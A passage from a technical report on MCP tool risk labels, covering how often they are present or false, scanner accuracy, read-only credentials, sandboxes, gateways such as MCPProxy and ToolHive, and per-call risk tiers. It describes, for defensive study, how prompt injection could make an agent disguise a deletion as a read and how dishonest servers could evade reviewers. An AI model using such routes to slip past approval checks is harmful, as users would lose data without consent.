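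Both sides must prepare the text in exactly the same way. When Bharti checked a scanner's stored verdicts against the registry, 34 of the 781 mismatches were false alarms caused by extra spaces. The other 747, about 4% of all stored verdicts, were for outdated descriptions. Only 13 of these verdicts had passed their expiry date, so checking expiry dates alone would have missed nearly all of them. About half had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

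A hash can detect a change only in something the client or reviewer receives.

| Change after review | Server on the user's computer | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| The developer relabels `delete_note` as read-only | The definition's hash changes | The definition's hash changes |
| `list_notes` starts deleting expired notes, with the same definition | The program's hash changes | Neither the client nor the reviewer sees a change |

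For a server on the user's computer, the client can pin the program file as well as the tool definition. A remote server sends only definitions and results, so the client has no program file to check. OpenAI has the same problem because it keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code, and tool calls go to the live server.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests a Cisco scanner that reads only the tool list. The scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of harmless ones, so it did no better than chance. Its misses included attacks that altered only the server's code. The researchers used the scanner's text-matching rules without its optional language model. The model might have recognised some reworded attacks, but it couldn't have found a code change that left the tool list unchanged.

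Repeated testing could help. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask developers for test accounts, so a reviewer could use one to call `list_notes` every week and check whether any notes had changed. A dishonest developer could still program the tool to recognise the test account and leave its notes unchanged.

### Scale and skill

Automated scanners can review thousands of servers, but their results are often wrong. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing security scanners on 64,611 different servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of them as risky, which is too many to help a reviewer decide where to start. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Results were also inconsistent between scanners.

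Kraishan's own scanner did slightly better, with 56% of 294 sampled findings judged correct, but its accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. For software dependencies without a fixed version, which a program can spot in a single line, 93% of findings were correct. For command injection, where an attacker's text may end up running as a command, only 17% were. Detecting command injection requires tracing what the code does with a value, and checking a read-only label can require similar work.

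Combining scanners doesn't automatically solve the problem. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446. The most sensitive scanner caught about 61% of the skills it should have flagged.

Testing each suspected flaw can remove some false alarms. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to look for flaws in a server's tools and then tries to confirm them in a sandbox. The researchers checked its findings by hand for 100 sampled servers and treat the counts for the rest as signs of risk, not confirmed flaws. The sandbox tests can fail when a server needs a password or an outside service, so they work less well for many servers that handle private data.

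All these scanners look for security flaws or malicious content, so their error rates don't show how well a reviewer would check labels. Telling whether a tool deletes data is often simpler. Yao and colleagues had two models read tools' code, and agreement between them was high. That result is more encouraging for McLuckie's proposal than the scanner studies are, at least where the reviewer can get the code.

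Human checking may be more practical than one would expect from the number of servers. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of attacks through MCP tools, people spent an average of 189 seconds per server checking what its tools could do and another 379 seconds testing them. At that rate, checking and testing all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census once would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Bharti found that about 1.5% of registry entries change on a typical day. Rechecking those would take about 44 hours of work a day, or a team of five or six people.

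These estimates are rough, because the people in the 2025 study worked from the results of an automated analysis and weren't checking labels. Still, a large company could afford a team of that size. Hidden changes on remote servers are a harder problem, because more staff wouldn't give the company access to the code.

### Would reviewing popular servers be enough?

A registry could save effort by reviewing only the most widely used servers. If a few hundred servers receive most tool calls, careful reviews of those would cover most of what agents do. Anthropic does something similar when it selects especially useful servers for Verified review.

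The idea is plausible, but these studies don't show how much use such reviews would cover. Kraishan measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The median server had one star, and 7,156 had none. This suggests few servers attract much attention, but stars don't measure how often a server is called. A company's internal notes server could have no stars and handle thousands of calls a day. Directory operators are better placed to measure use. Anthropic, for example, already shows plugin developers how many calls each of their MCP servers receives.

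A server's popularity can't replace a review. In Kraishan's scan, 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers had a serious finding. The share was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth, but it rose and fell in between. Overall, the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

Partial coverage also matters less if clients treat unreviewed servers cautiously. Under McLuckie's proposal, an obscure server keeps MCP's defaults, so its users see more approval prompts but lose no protection. Claude doesn't distinguish between Community and Verified servers in this way. To benefit from selective review, a client would have to let labels remove prompts only on servers whose labels someone has checked.

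## The case for enforced limits on what tools can do

A reviewer can confirm that `list_notes` only reads notes, but the tool could be changed next month to delete them. One response is that no label should be treated as a safety guarantee, whether it comes from the server's developer, the client or a registry. If something must never happen, the user or their employer should make it impossible by restricting which passwords, files or network connections the server can use.

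Anthropic's tests showed that classifiers and approval prompts both let some harmful calls through. If a password doesn't give permission to delete records, every attempt to delete them with that password fails, whether a hostile developer, a prompt injection or the model's own mistake caused the attempt.

### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints, such as risk labels, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. They would put contracts in the authorization layer, which checks who may do what; the transport, which carries messages between client and server; or the runtime, where the server's code runs.

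Hints are still useful when contracts are in place. An enforced limit can reduce the loss from a harmful call, and a client can then skip a prompt based on a less reliable label, under the inequality given earlier.

### Credentials that can't write

Suppose the notes server keeps its notes in a database. The server logs in with a credential, such as a user name and password, and the database checks each command against that account's privileges. If the account can read rows but not delete them, the database rejects any deletion, regardless of which tool sent it or how the developer labelled that tool.

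Supabase, which hosts databases, offers enforced limits as options on its MCP server. If a user adds `read_only=true` to the server's address, the server runs all database queries as a read-only user and disables its other tools that make changes, such as `delete_branch`. Another setting limits the server to one project. Supabase recommends both settings, but neither is on by default.

The read-only setting matters most for `execute_sql`, which runs any database query the model writes in SQL. The tool can count rows or delete a whole table, so no fixed label describes it well. If it connected as a read-only database user, a read-only label would be accurate for every query, at least with regard to the data in that database.

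A server can also try to enforce the limit by inspecting each query, but this is less reliable. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* disclosed that the filter in one of Amazon's database servers was incomplete and could let an attacker change data despite the read-only restriction. AWS fixed the filter, but it calls a database user with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another server that failed to enforce its read-only mode properly.

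Limits inside a database can also require someone to classify operations, because a query that looks like a read can call a function that changes something. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* explains how an administrator can lock a database user into read-only sessions. The administrator must mark certain low-level functions as allowed, either individually or by adopting a predefined group, before the user can call them in those sessions.

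### Sandboxes and true labels

A sandbox can set similar limits for files on the user's computer. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes one for local servers on macOS and Linux. The user lists the folders where a server may write and the web domains it may contact. The user also lists the paths it may not read, so a private folder stays readable if the user forgets to list it.

A sandbox can enforce a read-only label. Suppose the notes are files, and the sandbox lets the server read them but not write anywhere. `list_notes` then can't delete expired notes, even if the developer adds code to do so, so the client no longer has to trust the label.

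The same sandbox would break `create_note` and `delete_note`, because all the server's tools share one process and one set of permissions. A user who wanted all the tools could run two copies of the server, one without write access that could run without prompts, and one with write access that would need approval for each call.

VS Code doesn't make this distinction and automatically approves all tool calls to a server running in the sandbox. If the user allows writing to the notes folder, `delete_note` therefore runs without a prompt. The sandbox protects the rest of the disk, but it lets the agent delete any note in that folder, however important.

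Automatic approval makes more sense for a server that controls a web browser, the example in VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*. Approving every page visit would be tedious, and the sandbox separates the browser work from the user's computer. The guide tells users to try sandboxing in the Local harness, but Microsoft is retiring that harness, and the portable configuration format for its replacement has no setting for sandboxing individual servers.

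### GitHub's read-only mode

A server can also leave out the tools that write. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had enabled as of March 2026. According to GitHub (2026), the server in this mode offers only read-only tools, even if the user's settings request a write tool by name.

In a test described in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), `create_repository` was missing from the tool list, and the server returned an "unknown tool" error when the author called it anyway. Read-only mode therefore blocks the call as well as hiding the tool from the model.

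The server's source code shows that this limit depends on labels. In read-only mode, the server keeps a tool only if its `readOnlyHint` is true. It therefore removes unlabeled tools, which is the cautious choice, but it would keep a tool that can write data if that tool were falsely labeled read-only. GitHub is in a good position to prevent this because it writes both the tools and the labels. The Classmethod article still recommends combining read-only mode with an access token with restricted permissions.

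GitHub's older type of token can't always replace read-only mode. Its `repo` permission covers both reading the logs of automated jobs and starting those jobs, while read-only mode can allow the first without the second. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can also grant read access alone, and they would still block a write if read-only mode failed.

Read-only mode also works best when the developer keeps reading and writing in separate tools. In January 2026, GitHub consolidated its project-management tools into `projects_list`, `projects_get` and `projects_write`. If it had combined all three into one tool, read-only mode would have removed the reads as well.

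### Gateways that turn labels into permissions

A gateway is a program that forwards tool calls from the client to its servers. It can apply one policy to many servers and reject calls that break that policy. MCPProxy, the gateway Dumbris describes, bases part of its policy on labels.

MCPProxy gives the agent three general tools for running the servers' own tools: `call_tool_read`, `call_tool_write` and `call_tool_destructive`. A deletion works as follows:

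1. The agent searches for a suitable tool, and MCPProxy returns `delete_note` with its labels and a recommended call type. This is "destructive" for a tool with a destructive label, "read" for one with a read-only label and "write" for one with no labels.
2. The agent picks a call type, which need not be the recommended one, and supplies the tool's name and arguments.
3. The client applies the user's approval setting for that call type. MCPProxy suggests approving reads automatically and asking about the other two.
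4. MCPProxy checks whether the agent's access token permits the call type and whether the type is compatible with the tool's labels. It then forwards or rejects the call.

The recommendation for unlabelled tools is less cautious than MCP's default, which treats them as destructive. The table shows the label check from MCPProxy's *Intent Declaration* applied to `delete_note`, with the gateway's strict setting on (the default).

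| Labels on `delete_note` | Called as "read" | Called as "write" | Called as "destructive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true` | Reject | Reject | Allow |
| `readOnlyHint: true` (a false label) | Allow | Allow with a warning | Allow |
| None | Allow | Allow | Allow |

When the destructive label is present, the gateway prevents a prompt injection from getting the agent to pass off a deletion as a read. But if the tool is falsely labeled read-only, MCPProxy recommends the "read" type, a token limited to reads permits the call, and a client with the suggested settings approves it automatically, so the server deletes the note.

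Missing labels leave another gap. MCPProxy recommends "write" for an unlabelled tool, but the gateway allows the call if the agent chooses "read". An agent with a read-only token could therefore call an unlabelled `delete_note`, even though Dumbris writes that an agent compromised by prompt injection can't exceed its token's permissions.

Mistakes in the gateway can have the same effect as false labels. MCPProxy once had a bug that made it recommend "read" by default instead of following a tool's configuration. Until version 0.21.3, its check for changed tools also ignored labels, so a developer could relabel `delete_note` as read-only without triggering a new review.

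Stacklok's gateway, ToolHive, can block tools that have no labels. Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar* includes a sample policy that permits only tools labeled read-only. Under this policy, ToolHive hides all other tools and rejects direct calls to them. According to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*, ToolHive takes labels only from the server's tool list, so a malicious client can't relabel a tool in its own request. A dishonest server can still mislabel its tools, and Stacklok acknowledges that enforcement is "only as trustworthy as the server providing the annotations".

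Stacklok describes automatic permission for new tools with safe labels as an advantage. But a new tool falsely labeled as safe would also be permitted, whereas a fixed list of permitted tool names, as in Metere's admission system, would keep it out.

If a server's labels are false, something other than the labels has to limit what the server can do. MCPProxy can run each local server in a Docker container, which has its own separate files, but this is off by default (MCPProxy, 2026). A container can protect notes stored on the user's computer, but not notes in an online account if the server has a key that allows deletion, because MCPProxy passes such keys into the container.

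### Servers on someone else's machines

The user's sandbox can't restrict a server that runs elsewhere. VS Code's settings for remote servers have no sandbox option, and Docker says its sandbox gateway only connects to a remote server. The limits a user can set depend on where the notes are.

| Location of the notes | What can stop `list_notes` from deleting them |
|---|---|
| Files on the user's computer, with a local server | A sandbox that blocks writing |
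| An account with another company, which the server reaches with a token | A token that allows only reading |
| The server operator's own machines | Only the operator's controls |

A read-only token limits what even a dishonest remote server can do, because the company that stores the notes checks the token. If the server's operator also stores the notes, the user has to rely on the operator to enforce the limit. This is true for customers who use Supabase's hosted server, since Supabase both stores their data and applies the read-only setting, though they already trust it with the data.

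### Tools that need to write

Many useful tools have to make changes. An agent that clears out old shopping lists needs permission to delete, and its credential can't be limited to old lists unless the database stores them separately from the ones the user still wants. For servers that write to a database, AWS recommends granting only the privileges they need on the tables they need. This could prevent the agent from deleting the user's diary, if it is in a different table, but not this week's shopping list.

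A gateway can sometimes set a narrower limit. ToolHive's policies can check simple arguments, so if `delete_note` took a folder name, an administrator could permit deletions only in the "shopping" folder. For a more complex argument, such as a list of notes, the policy can check only whether the argument is present. The limit also depends on the server deleting notes only from the folder named in the call. An approval prompt or a classifier is still useful for deletions within that folder.

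Blocking writes doesn't prevent leaks. An agent with read-only access could still copy private notes into a web search. Preventing this calls for rules that track data across a whole session.

### Who sets the limits?

Someone still has to decide which servers get which credentials, folders and domains. This also means classifying risk, but at setup instead of before each call. It can be easier than classifying tools, because an administrator doesn't need to know what a notes server's tools do to decide that the server should never change payroll records.

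Setting tighter limits requires knowing more about the server. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for risky capabilities, such as writing files or running commands. The program then recommends container and file settings that give the server as little access as possible. Someone must still decide whether the server should have each capability.

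Labels can also affect which tools an agent is permitted to use. Stacklok's *Introduction to enterprise authorization* describes a "reader" role that an administrator can restrict to tools the server itself labels as read-only. How well the role then limits an agent depends on whether the developer labeled the tools accurately.

Mistakes at setup tend to leave limits too loose. Users have a reason to loosen a limit when it makes a tool fail, but nobody has an immediate reason to tighten one while everything works. Many users also never set a limit. 83% of GitHub users don't have read-only mode on, though some of them surely need to write, so that figure doesn't measure carelessness. Someone has to turn on GitHub's mode, Supabase's read-only setting and MCPProxy's containers, while an approval prompt that a client shows by default also reaches people who never open the settings.

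## How complete and accurate published labels are

GitHub's read-only mode, Stacklok's "reader" role and the approval rules in VS Code and Codex all depend on developers labelling their tools accurately. Several researchers counted labels in 2026, so it is fairly clear how many tools have them, but there is much less evidence on how many of the labels are accurate.

### How many tools have labels

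Trofimov and Novikov (2026) made the largest count of published labels in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They copied the official registry on 27 July 2026 and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. The servers that responded listed 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server. The researchers read the tools' labels but did not call any of the tools.

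Of the tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four labels, and 61.7% had all four. However, one publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and all of its tools have all four labels. Without this publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

Many of the labels also have no effect. `destructiveHint` was set on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those were labelled read-only, and the hint doesn't apply to read-only tools. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` value that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. These two figures hardly change without the largest publisher (11.7% and 3.2%).

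The remaining 9.8%, or about 9,600 tools, were labelled non-destructive. A client that follows MCP's cautious defaults already assumes that unlabelled tools are destructive, so of the two destructiveness labels, only this one can change how it treats a tool. Read-only labels matter more in practice because more than half of all the tools had one (at least 26.0% when the largest publisher is excluded).

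The 3.1% figure is far below the 21% of tools (319 of 1,519) that Yao and colleagues found to be destructive in the 40 repositories they examined in full. Their sample is different, and their definition of destructive is broader than MCP's because it includes sending messages. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, though the share could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. A client that asks for approval only when a tool is labelled destructive would miss all of these, while one that asks about every unlabelled tool would miss only those labelled read-only or non-destructive.

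#### Servers on the user's computer

The census covered only remote servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own computer. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active ones published through npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 started; 53 needed credentials, 150 failed to start properly, and two packages were unavailable.

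The servers that started had 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no labels. Each of the 194 servers with any tools had labels on either all of them (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). An earlier, unreleased run had found four partly labelled servers, so Afsar doesn't conclude that they never occur.

This pattern makes the 58.8% figure less certain than is usual for a sample of 2,766 tools. The largest server had 300 tools, so its developer's decision alone changed the result by about 11 percentage points. The share of servers with labels, 37%, is more certain, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

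Afsar had previously run the same test on 24 well-known, hand-picked servers, where only 41.5% of tools had no labels. Afsar attributes the difference to the reference servers in that set, whose developers tend to write labels. But only 16 of the 24 servers started, and they had about 200 tools in total, so two or three servers could account for the whole difference.

Afsar's sample contains no labels from servers that needed credentials, which is a more important gap in the evidence. Those servers often give access to private accounts, where a wrong deletion can do real harm.

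#### Popular projects on GitHub

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found far fewer labels in popular projects. They searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked the results by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. They excluded developer frameworks, projects where MCP was a minor feature, and servers that generate their tools while running. They then connected a client to each server and collected its tool list.

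Only 325 of the 1,856 tools, or 17.5%, had anything in the `annotations` field. The share with risk labels may be slightly lower, since some tools may use the field only for a display title.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Servers | Tools | Share with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote servers that answered | 4,838 | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 52.8% |
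| Afsar, local servers picked by hand | 16 | About 200 | 58.5% |
| Afsar, local servers drawn at random | 195 | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues, popular GitHub projects | 100 | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Removing the largest publisher lowers the share for remote servers by about 21 percentage points. That is about two-thirds of the gap between the top row and Afsar's random draw, but well under half of the gap between the top row and the GitHub projects. The type of server may explain some of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic require labels in their directories, which gives developers of remote servers a reason to add them. Someone who publishes a small local server on npm may never apply to a directory.

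Timing could matter too. The GitHub study's vulnerability records run to February 2026. Its tool lists may date from about the same time, which would make them several months older than the other two counts. Developers had less reason to write labels then, because under the rule Codex used that month, a label could only add approval prompts. None of the studies tests these explanations.

The 74.0% figure is the best measure of how many remote tools in the registry have labels, because it includes the largest publisher's tools, which are as available as anyone else's. But 52.8% better reflects how common labelling is among other publishers of remote servers. Afsar's random sample is the best guide to local JavaScript servers, but these made up only about 31% of the registry in August 2026, and the sample doesn't cover local servers written in Python.

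These figures don't show what share of agents' calls go to labelled tools, because the studies count an unused tool the same as one that handles thousands of calls a day. The studies also leave out the internal servers that companies run for their own staff, where the case for trusting labels is strongest.

### Labels copied across a catalogue

A tool can be labelled without anyone having thought about it. Four labels that can each be true, false or missing allow 81 combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use, but 39.9% of all tools were labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. When the largest publisher is excluded, that combination's share falls to 7.3%, and the largest group, 47.2% of tools, has no labels.

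These shares imply that about 80% of the largest publisher's tools have this combination. Trofimov and Novikov call it the publisher's template, but they don't infer anything about the publisher's intentions or check whether the labels were correct. If a publisher's tools only look up public data, one set of labels could be right for all of them. The same arithmetic implies that this publisher labelled about 3% of its tools destructive, so it did distinguish between some of them.

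A copied label is less useful to a client even when it is true. Suppose a publisher has 100 tools, 80 that only read data and 20 that change it. Before looking at the labels, a client should assume a 20% chance that any one tool changes data.

| How the publisher sets the labels | Tools labelled read-only | Of these, tools that make changes |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with one mistake | 81 | 1 (1.2%) |
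| Copied to every tool | 100 | 20 (20%) |

If the publisher chose each label separately, a read-only label lowers the chance that a tool makes changes from 20% to about 1%. If the publisher copied the read-only label to every tool, the chance stays at 20%, and the label doesn't help the client identify which tools make changes. 80 of the 100 copied labels are still correct, so a high share of correct labels isn't enough to make them useful.

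Copying labels from a template also causes errors to occur together. A developer who chooses each label separately may get one wrong and the next right, but a mistake in a template affects every tool it doesn't fit. A user who relies on one publisher for many tools therefore can't expect the errors to average out. However, a reviewer who finds one false label from a template knows to check all the publisher's other tools.

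A client can look for signs of copying by comparing the labels on a server's tools. If `list_notes` and `delete_note` have identical labels, the developer probably didn't choose them separately. Among servers that have several tools and use labels, 76.7% pass this test by using more than one combination of labels. But the labels often vary only slightly. On the median server, the most common combination covers 79.4% of the tools, or about nine out of 11.

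Copying is easier to detect from a registry than from a client. The largest publisher has about 35 tools per server, so a client connected to one of its servers has access to only a tiny part of the catalogue. The registry's operator could compare all 1,274 servers.

### Descriptions checked against code

Checking whether labels are true requires comparing them with what the tools do, not just counting them. The most detailed study of this kind, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares tools' code with their descriptions, not with their four labels. The study introduces a program called DCIChecker and runs it on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, all written in Python.

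DCIChecker reads the code without running it. For each tool, it works as follows:

1. It finds the tool in the server's code and extracts the name, description and input schema.
2. It collects the tool's main function and the project's own functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as deleting a file or contacting another computer.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description is consistent with the code.
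4. It separately asks the model whether the two are inconsistent.
5. If the answers differ, it shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

The program asks both questions because the wording affects the answer a lot. On 400 tools that the researchers also checked by hand, using only the question about consistency caught 47% of the inconsistent tools. The opposite question caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. A client that asks a model to classify tools could have the same problem, since "Is this tool safe to run?" may lead to different approval prompts than "Could this tool do damage?"

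#### Precision and recall

The full program did much better, with a precision (the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent) of 96.00% and a recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged) of 97.46%.

The recall figure doesn't apply directly to the full set of tools, because the program had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample but only about one in nine in the full set. Among the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, people found five inconsistent ones, or 2.5%. If the same share applies to all 15,123 unflagged tools that had descriptions, the program missed about 380, and its recall on the full set was about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five missed tools, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

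#### How many descriptions were wrong

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the 19,200 tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. Adjusting for the program's false positives and false negatives raises the second figure to about 13%.

Of the flagged cases, 75.2% were mismatches between a tool's described purpose and what its code does. The most common type, at 35.40% of all cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. These overstatements are unlikely to cause unapproved changes, because the tool does less than expected. For example, it may fail to search the user's cloud storage.

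The other 24.8% were undeclared side effects, which include heavy use of computing resources, data leaks and lasting changes to data or settings. Undeclared changes are the closest equivalent to a false read-only label. The study counts each case under its main type, and these changes are only part of the 24.8%, so they affect fewer than 3% of the tools with descriptions. That figure leaves out some hidden changes. For example, if a tool's description promises a file search but its code deletes the file, the study counts it as a mismatch in purpose.

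According to its description, one tool for a cryptocurrency exchange required the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders without asking. A developer who trusted that description might think their client didn't need its own approval prompt.

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared servers' code with descriptions of the whole server, such as README files. It rated 1,393 of 10,240 servers (13.6%) as matching their descriptions only partly or rarely. One server was documented as a read-only GitHub connection, but its code also contained a function for changing user information. The study's method counts any undocumented function as a mismatch, so a short README could lower a server's score even if it contained nothing false.

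Their results also offer some evidence that a known publisher isn't enough reason to trust a server. In the "Official" category, 14 of 41 servers had one of the two worst ratings, a higher share than in the whole sample. But 41 servers is a small group, and severe mismatches were rare among the most popular projects.

### Why a wrong description isn't a wrong label

The 9.93% rate can't be used as an error rate for labels. The table pairs four examples from Shi, Zhang and colleagues, some of them invented to illustrate a category, with labels that a developer might have written.

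| Description | What the code does | Possible label | Is the label true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files | `readOnlyHint: true` | Yes |
| Looks up the weather | Also saves the city to the user's history | `readOnlyHint: true` | No |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions | `readOnlyHint: false` | Yes |
| Converts a local PDF | Uploads the PDF to another company | `openWorldHint: false` | Probably not |

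All four descriptions are wrong, but two of the labels are true. A tool can also have an accurate description and a false label, such as a `delete_note` tool described as "Remove one note, given its id" and labeled read-only. DCIChecker would pass this tool because it doesn't check the label.

The description studies can't show whether label errors are rarer or more common than description errors. Label errors could be rarer because a developer has to get only four true-or-false values right, not several sentences. They could be more common because a false read-only label spares users an approval prompt and doesn't stop the tool from working.

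The DCIChecker study suggests that errors in labels will be unevenly spread. In that study, 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. In servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of the problems were of the server's most common type. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and reuse code templates from tool to tool, which could affect labels in the same way.

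### A test of the labels themselves

No large published study has compared the four labels with tools' code. Trofimov and Novikov note that their census records what servers declare, and that comparing this with what the tools do would require studying the code.

Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring how often labels are wrong. They judged from code whether tools were destructive and found that some destructive tools are labelled safe. But they measured how often a destructive call gets approval, and they didn't look for tools that add data but have a read-only label, such as a mislabelled `create_note`. Their broader definition of "destructive" would also make some correct labels look wrong.

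Their method could still serve as a model for the missing test:

1. Researchers draw servers at random, with a limit on how many come from any one publisher. They save the exact version of each server's code and run it to collect the labels that a client would receive.
2. From these servers, they mainly sample tools labelled read-only or non-destructive, since those labels remove approval prompts. They weight the results so that the final rates apply to all labelled tools.
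3. They write down how to apply MCP's definitions before they start. They have to decide, for example, whether a search tool that saves each query counts as read-only.
4. Two language models read each tool's code and assign the labels themselves, without seeing the developer's labels or each other's. A third model settles disagreements, and people check a sample.
5. The researchers add known errors to copies of some servers, for example by making `list_notes` delete expired notes through a function in another file. The share of these that the models catch shows how far to trust the other results.

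The last two steps worked well in Yao and colleagues' study, which tested whether models could identify the confirmation steps in a tool's code. The models were right about all 24 tools in a set of real servers, 20 of which the researchers had edited, and about all 30 servers the researchers had written for the test. DCIChecker's results are also encouraging. It caught 39 of 40 undeclared changes the researchers had planted.

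The third step could affect the result most. Under MCP's strict definition, a weather tool that saves the user's search history isn't read-only, but many developers would probably say it is. A study should therefore publish two mislabeling rates, one that counts every stored record as a change and one that counts only changes to the user's own data. If the rate were high under the strict rule but low under the looser one, that would mean developers mostly disagree with the definition, and few of their labels would put the user's data at risk.

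The study should also count errors that remove approval prompts separately from errors that only add them.

If about 1 in 50 read-only labels were false, a sample of roughly 750 independently chosen tools would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. In practice the sample would need to be larger, because tools from the same developer tend to share mistakes. The measured rate could replace the 1 in 100 assumed in this report to work out when a client can skip a prompt.

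Remote servers would be much harder to include. By Afsar's count, about half of the servers in the registry were available only remotely in August 2026. For these, researchers would have to rely on test accounts, which can miss changes that happen only under certain conditions. The results would also apply only to the versions tested, because labels can become false when developers change their servers, as Kraishan's census suggests many do.

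## Whether risk belongs to the tool, the call or the session

An accurate tool label can still misrepresent the risk of a particular call. For example, a tool named `manage_files` might list, read or delete files depending on its `action` argument. Because some calls delete files, the developer has to label the tool destructive. The client then warns the user even when a call only lists a folder.

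Developers can often avoid this by splitting the tool, as Anthropic's directory requires for tools that can send any request to a service. Splitting doesn't work for a tool like `execute_sql`, whose argument can be any database query.

### Labels for a single call

SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed letting a client ask the server for labels that fit one call. This is the GitHub username of Sam Morrow, a co-author of the maintainers' blog post on labels. An SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a formal suggestion for changing MCP. With `manage_files`, the exchange would work as follows:

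1. The server's tool list labels `manage_files` destructive and includes a field showing that the server can give more specific labels.
2. The model proposes a call with `action` set to "read".
3. The client sends the tool's name and the proposed arguments to the server in a `tools/resolve` request.
4. The server returns the tool's full definition, now labelled read-only and non-destructive.
5. The client applies its approval policy to the new labels and runs the call without a prompt.

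If `action` were "delete", the server would keep the destructive label and the client would ask the user. Clients that don't support the feature would keep using the original labels, which describe the worst case. A client could skip the extra request whenever it wasn't going to ask the user anyway.

Morrow's first version returned only the labels. A reviewer, findleyr, warned that MCP could end up with a separate advance check for every purpose, so the revised version returns the tool's whole definition. Later extensions could use the same exchange for a call's cost or the permissions it needs. Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal but asked what a client should do if the new definition had a different input schema, because the arguments the client had just sent might no longer be valid.

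#### The same server answers

A server that gives false labels in its tool list can also give a false second answer. The original labels are meant to describe the worst case, so the second answer can only remove precautions, and a client should ignore it if the server is untrusted.

A `tools/resolve` request can even do harm, because it sends the arguments to the server before the user sees an approval prompt, which normally comes first. For example, the hostile `search_help` tool described earlier would receive the user's private notes before the user could refuse. A client should therefore make these requests only to servers it already trusts with the arguments.

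Per-call labels are also harder to review. A reviewer can use a hash to detect changes to a fixed set of labels, but this doesn't work for labels that the server computes for each call. The reviewer would have to read the code that produces them.

The proposal would be an improvement for a trusted server. The code for `manage_files` already has to distinguish reading from deleting, so an honest developer could set accurate labels with little extra work.

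#### Risk tiers from outside the server

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) presents StepGate, a system that sorts each call into one of four tiers using rules that don't come from the server. A small local model proposes each action, and a stronger model takes over when the action looks uncertain or risky.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads data without changing anything outside | Search calendar events |
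| R1 | Makes a reversible change with little impact | Save an email draft, rename one of the user's own files |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Email someone outside the organisation, share a file with them |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file, delete emails in bulk |

A call's risk tier depends on its arguments as well as the tool. A narrow search and a bulk export can fall into different tiers even if both only read data. MCP's labels also don't distinguish saving a draft from sending it, because both actions are arguably additive.

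However, someone has to write the rules. Younesi's longer tests used only 20 tools, for calendars, email, files and search. A client that connects to a stranger's server has no ready-made rules for that server's tools and still relies on its schema to interpret the arguments. Younesi would let clients use MCP's labels as one input, but only alongside a local policy.

There is also little evidence that the tiers helped. When the same share of steps went to the stronger model, StepGate completed 82.7% of 52 tasks both with and without the risk information. It took two wrong actions at R2 or above with the information and three without it. None of the tasks included R3 actions, so the results don't cover the most dangerous calls.

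### The lethal trifecta

Even accurate ratings for individual calls can miss harm that comes from several calls together. In June 2025, according to Dumbris, the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

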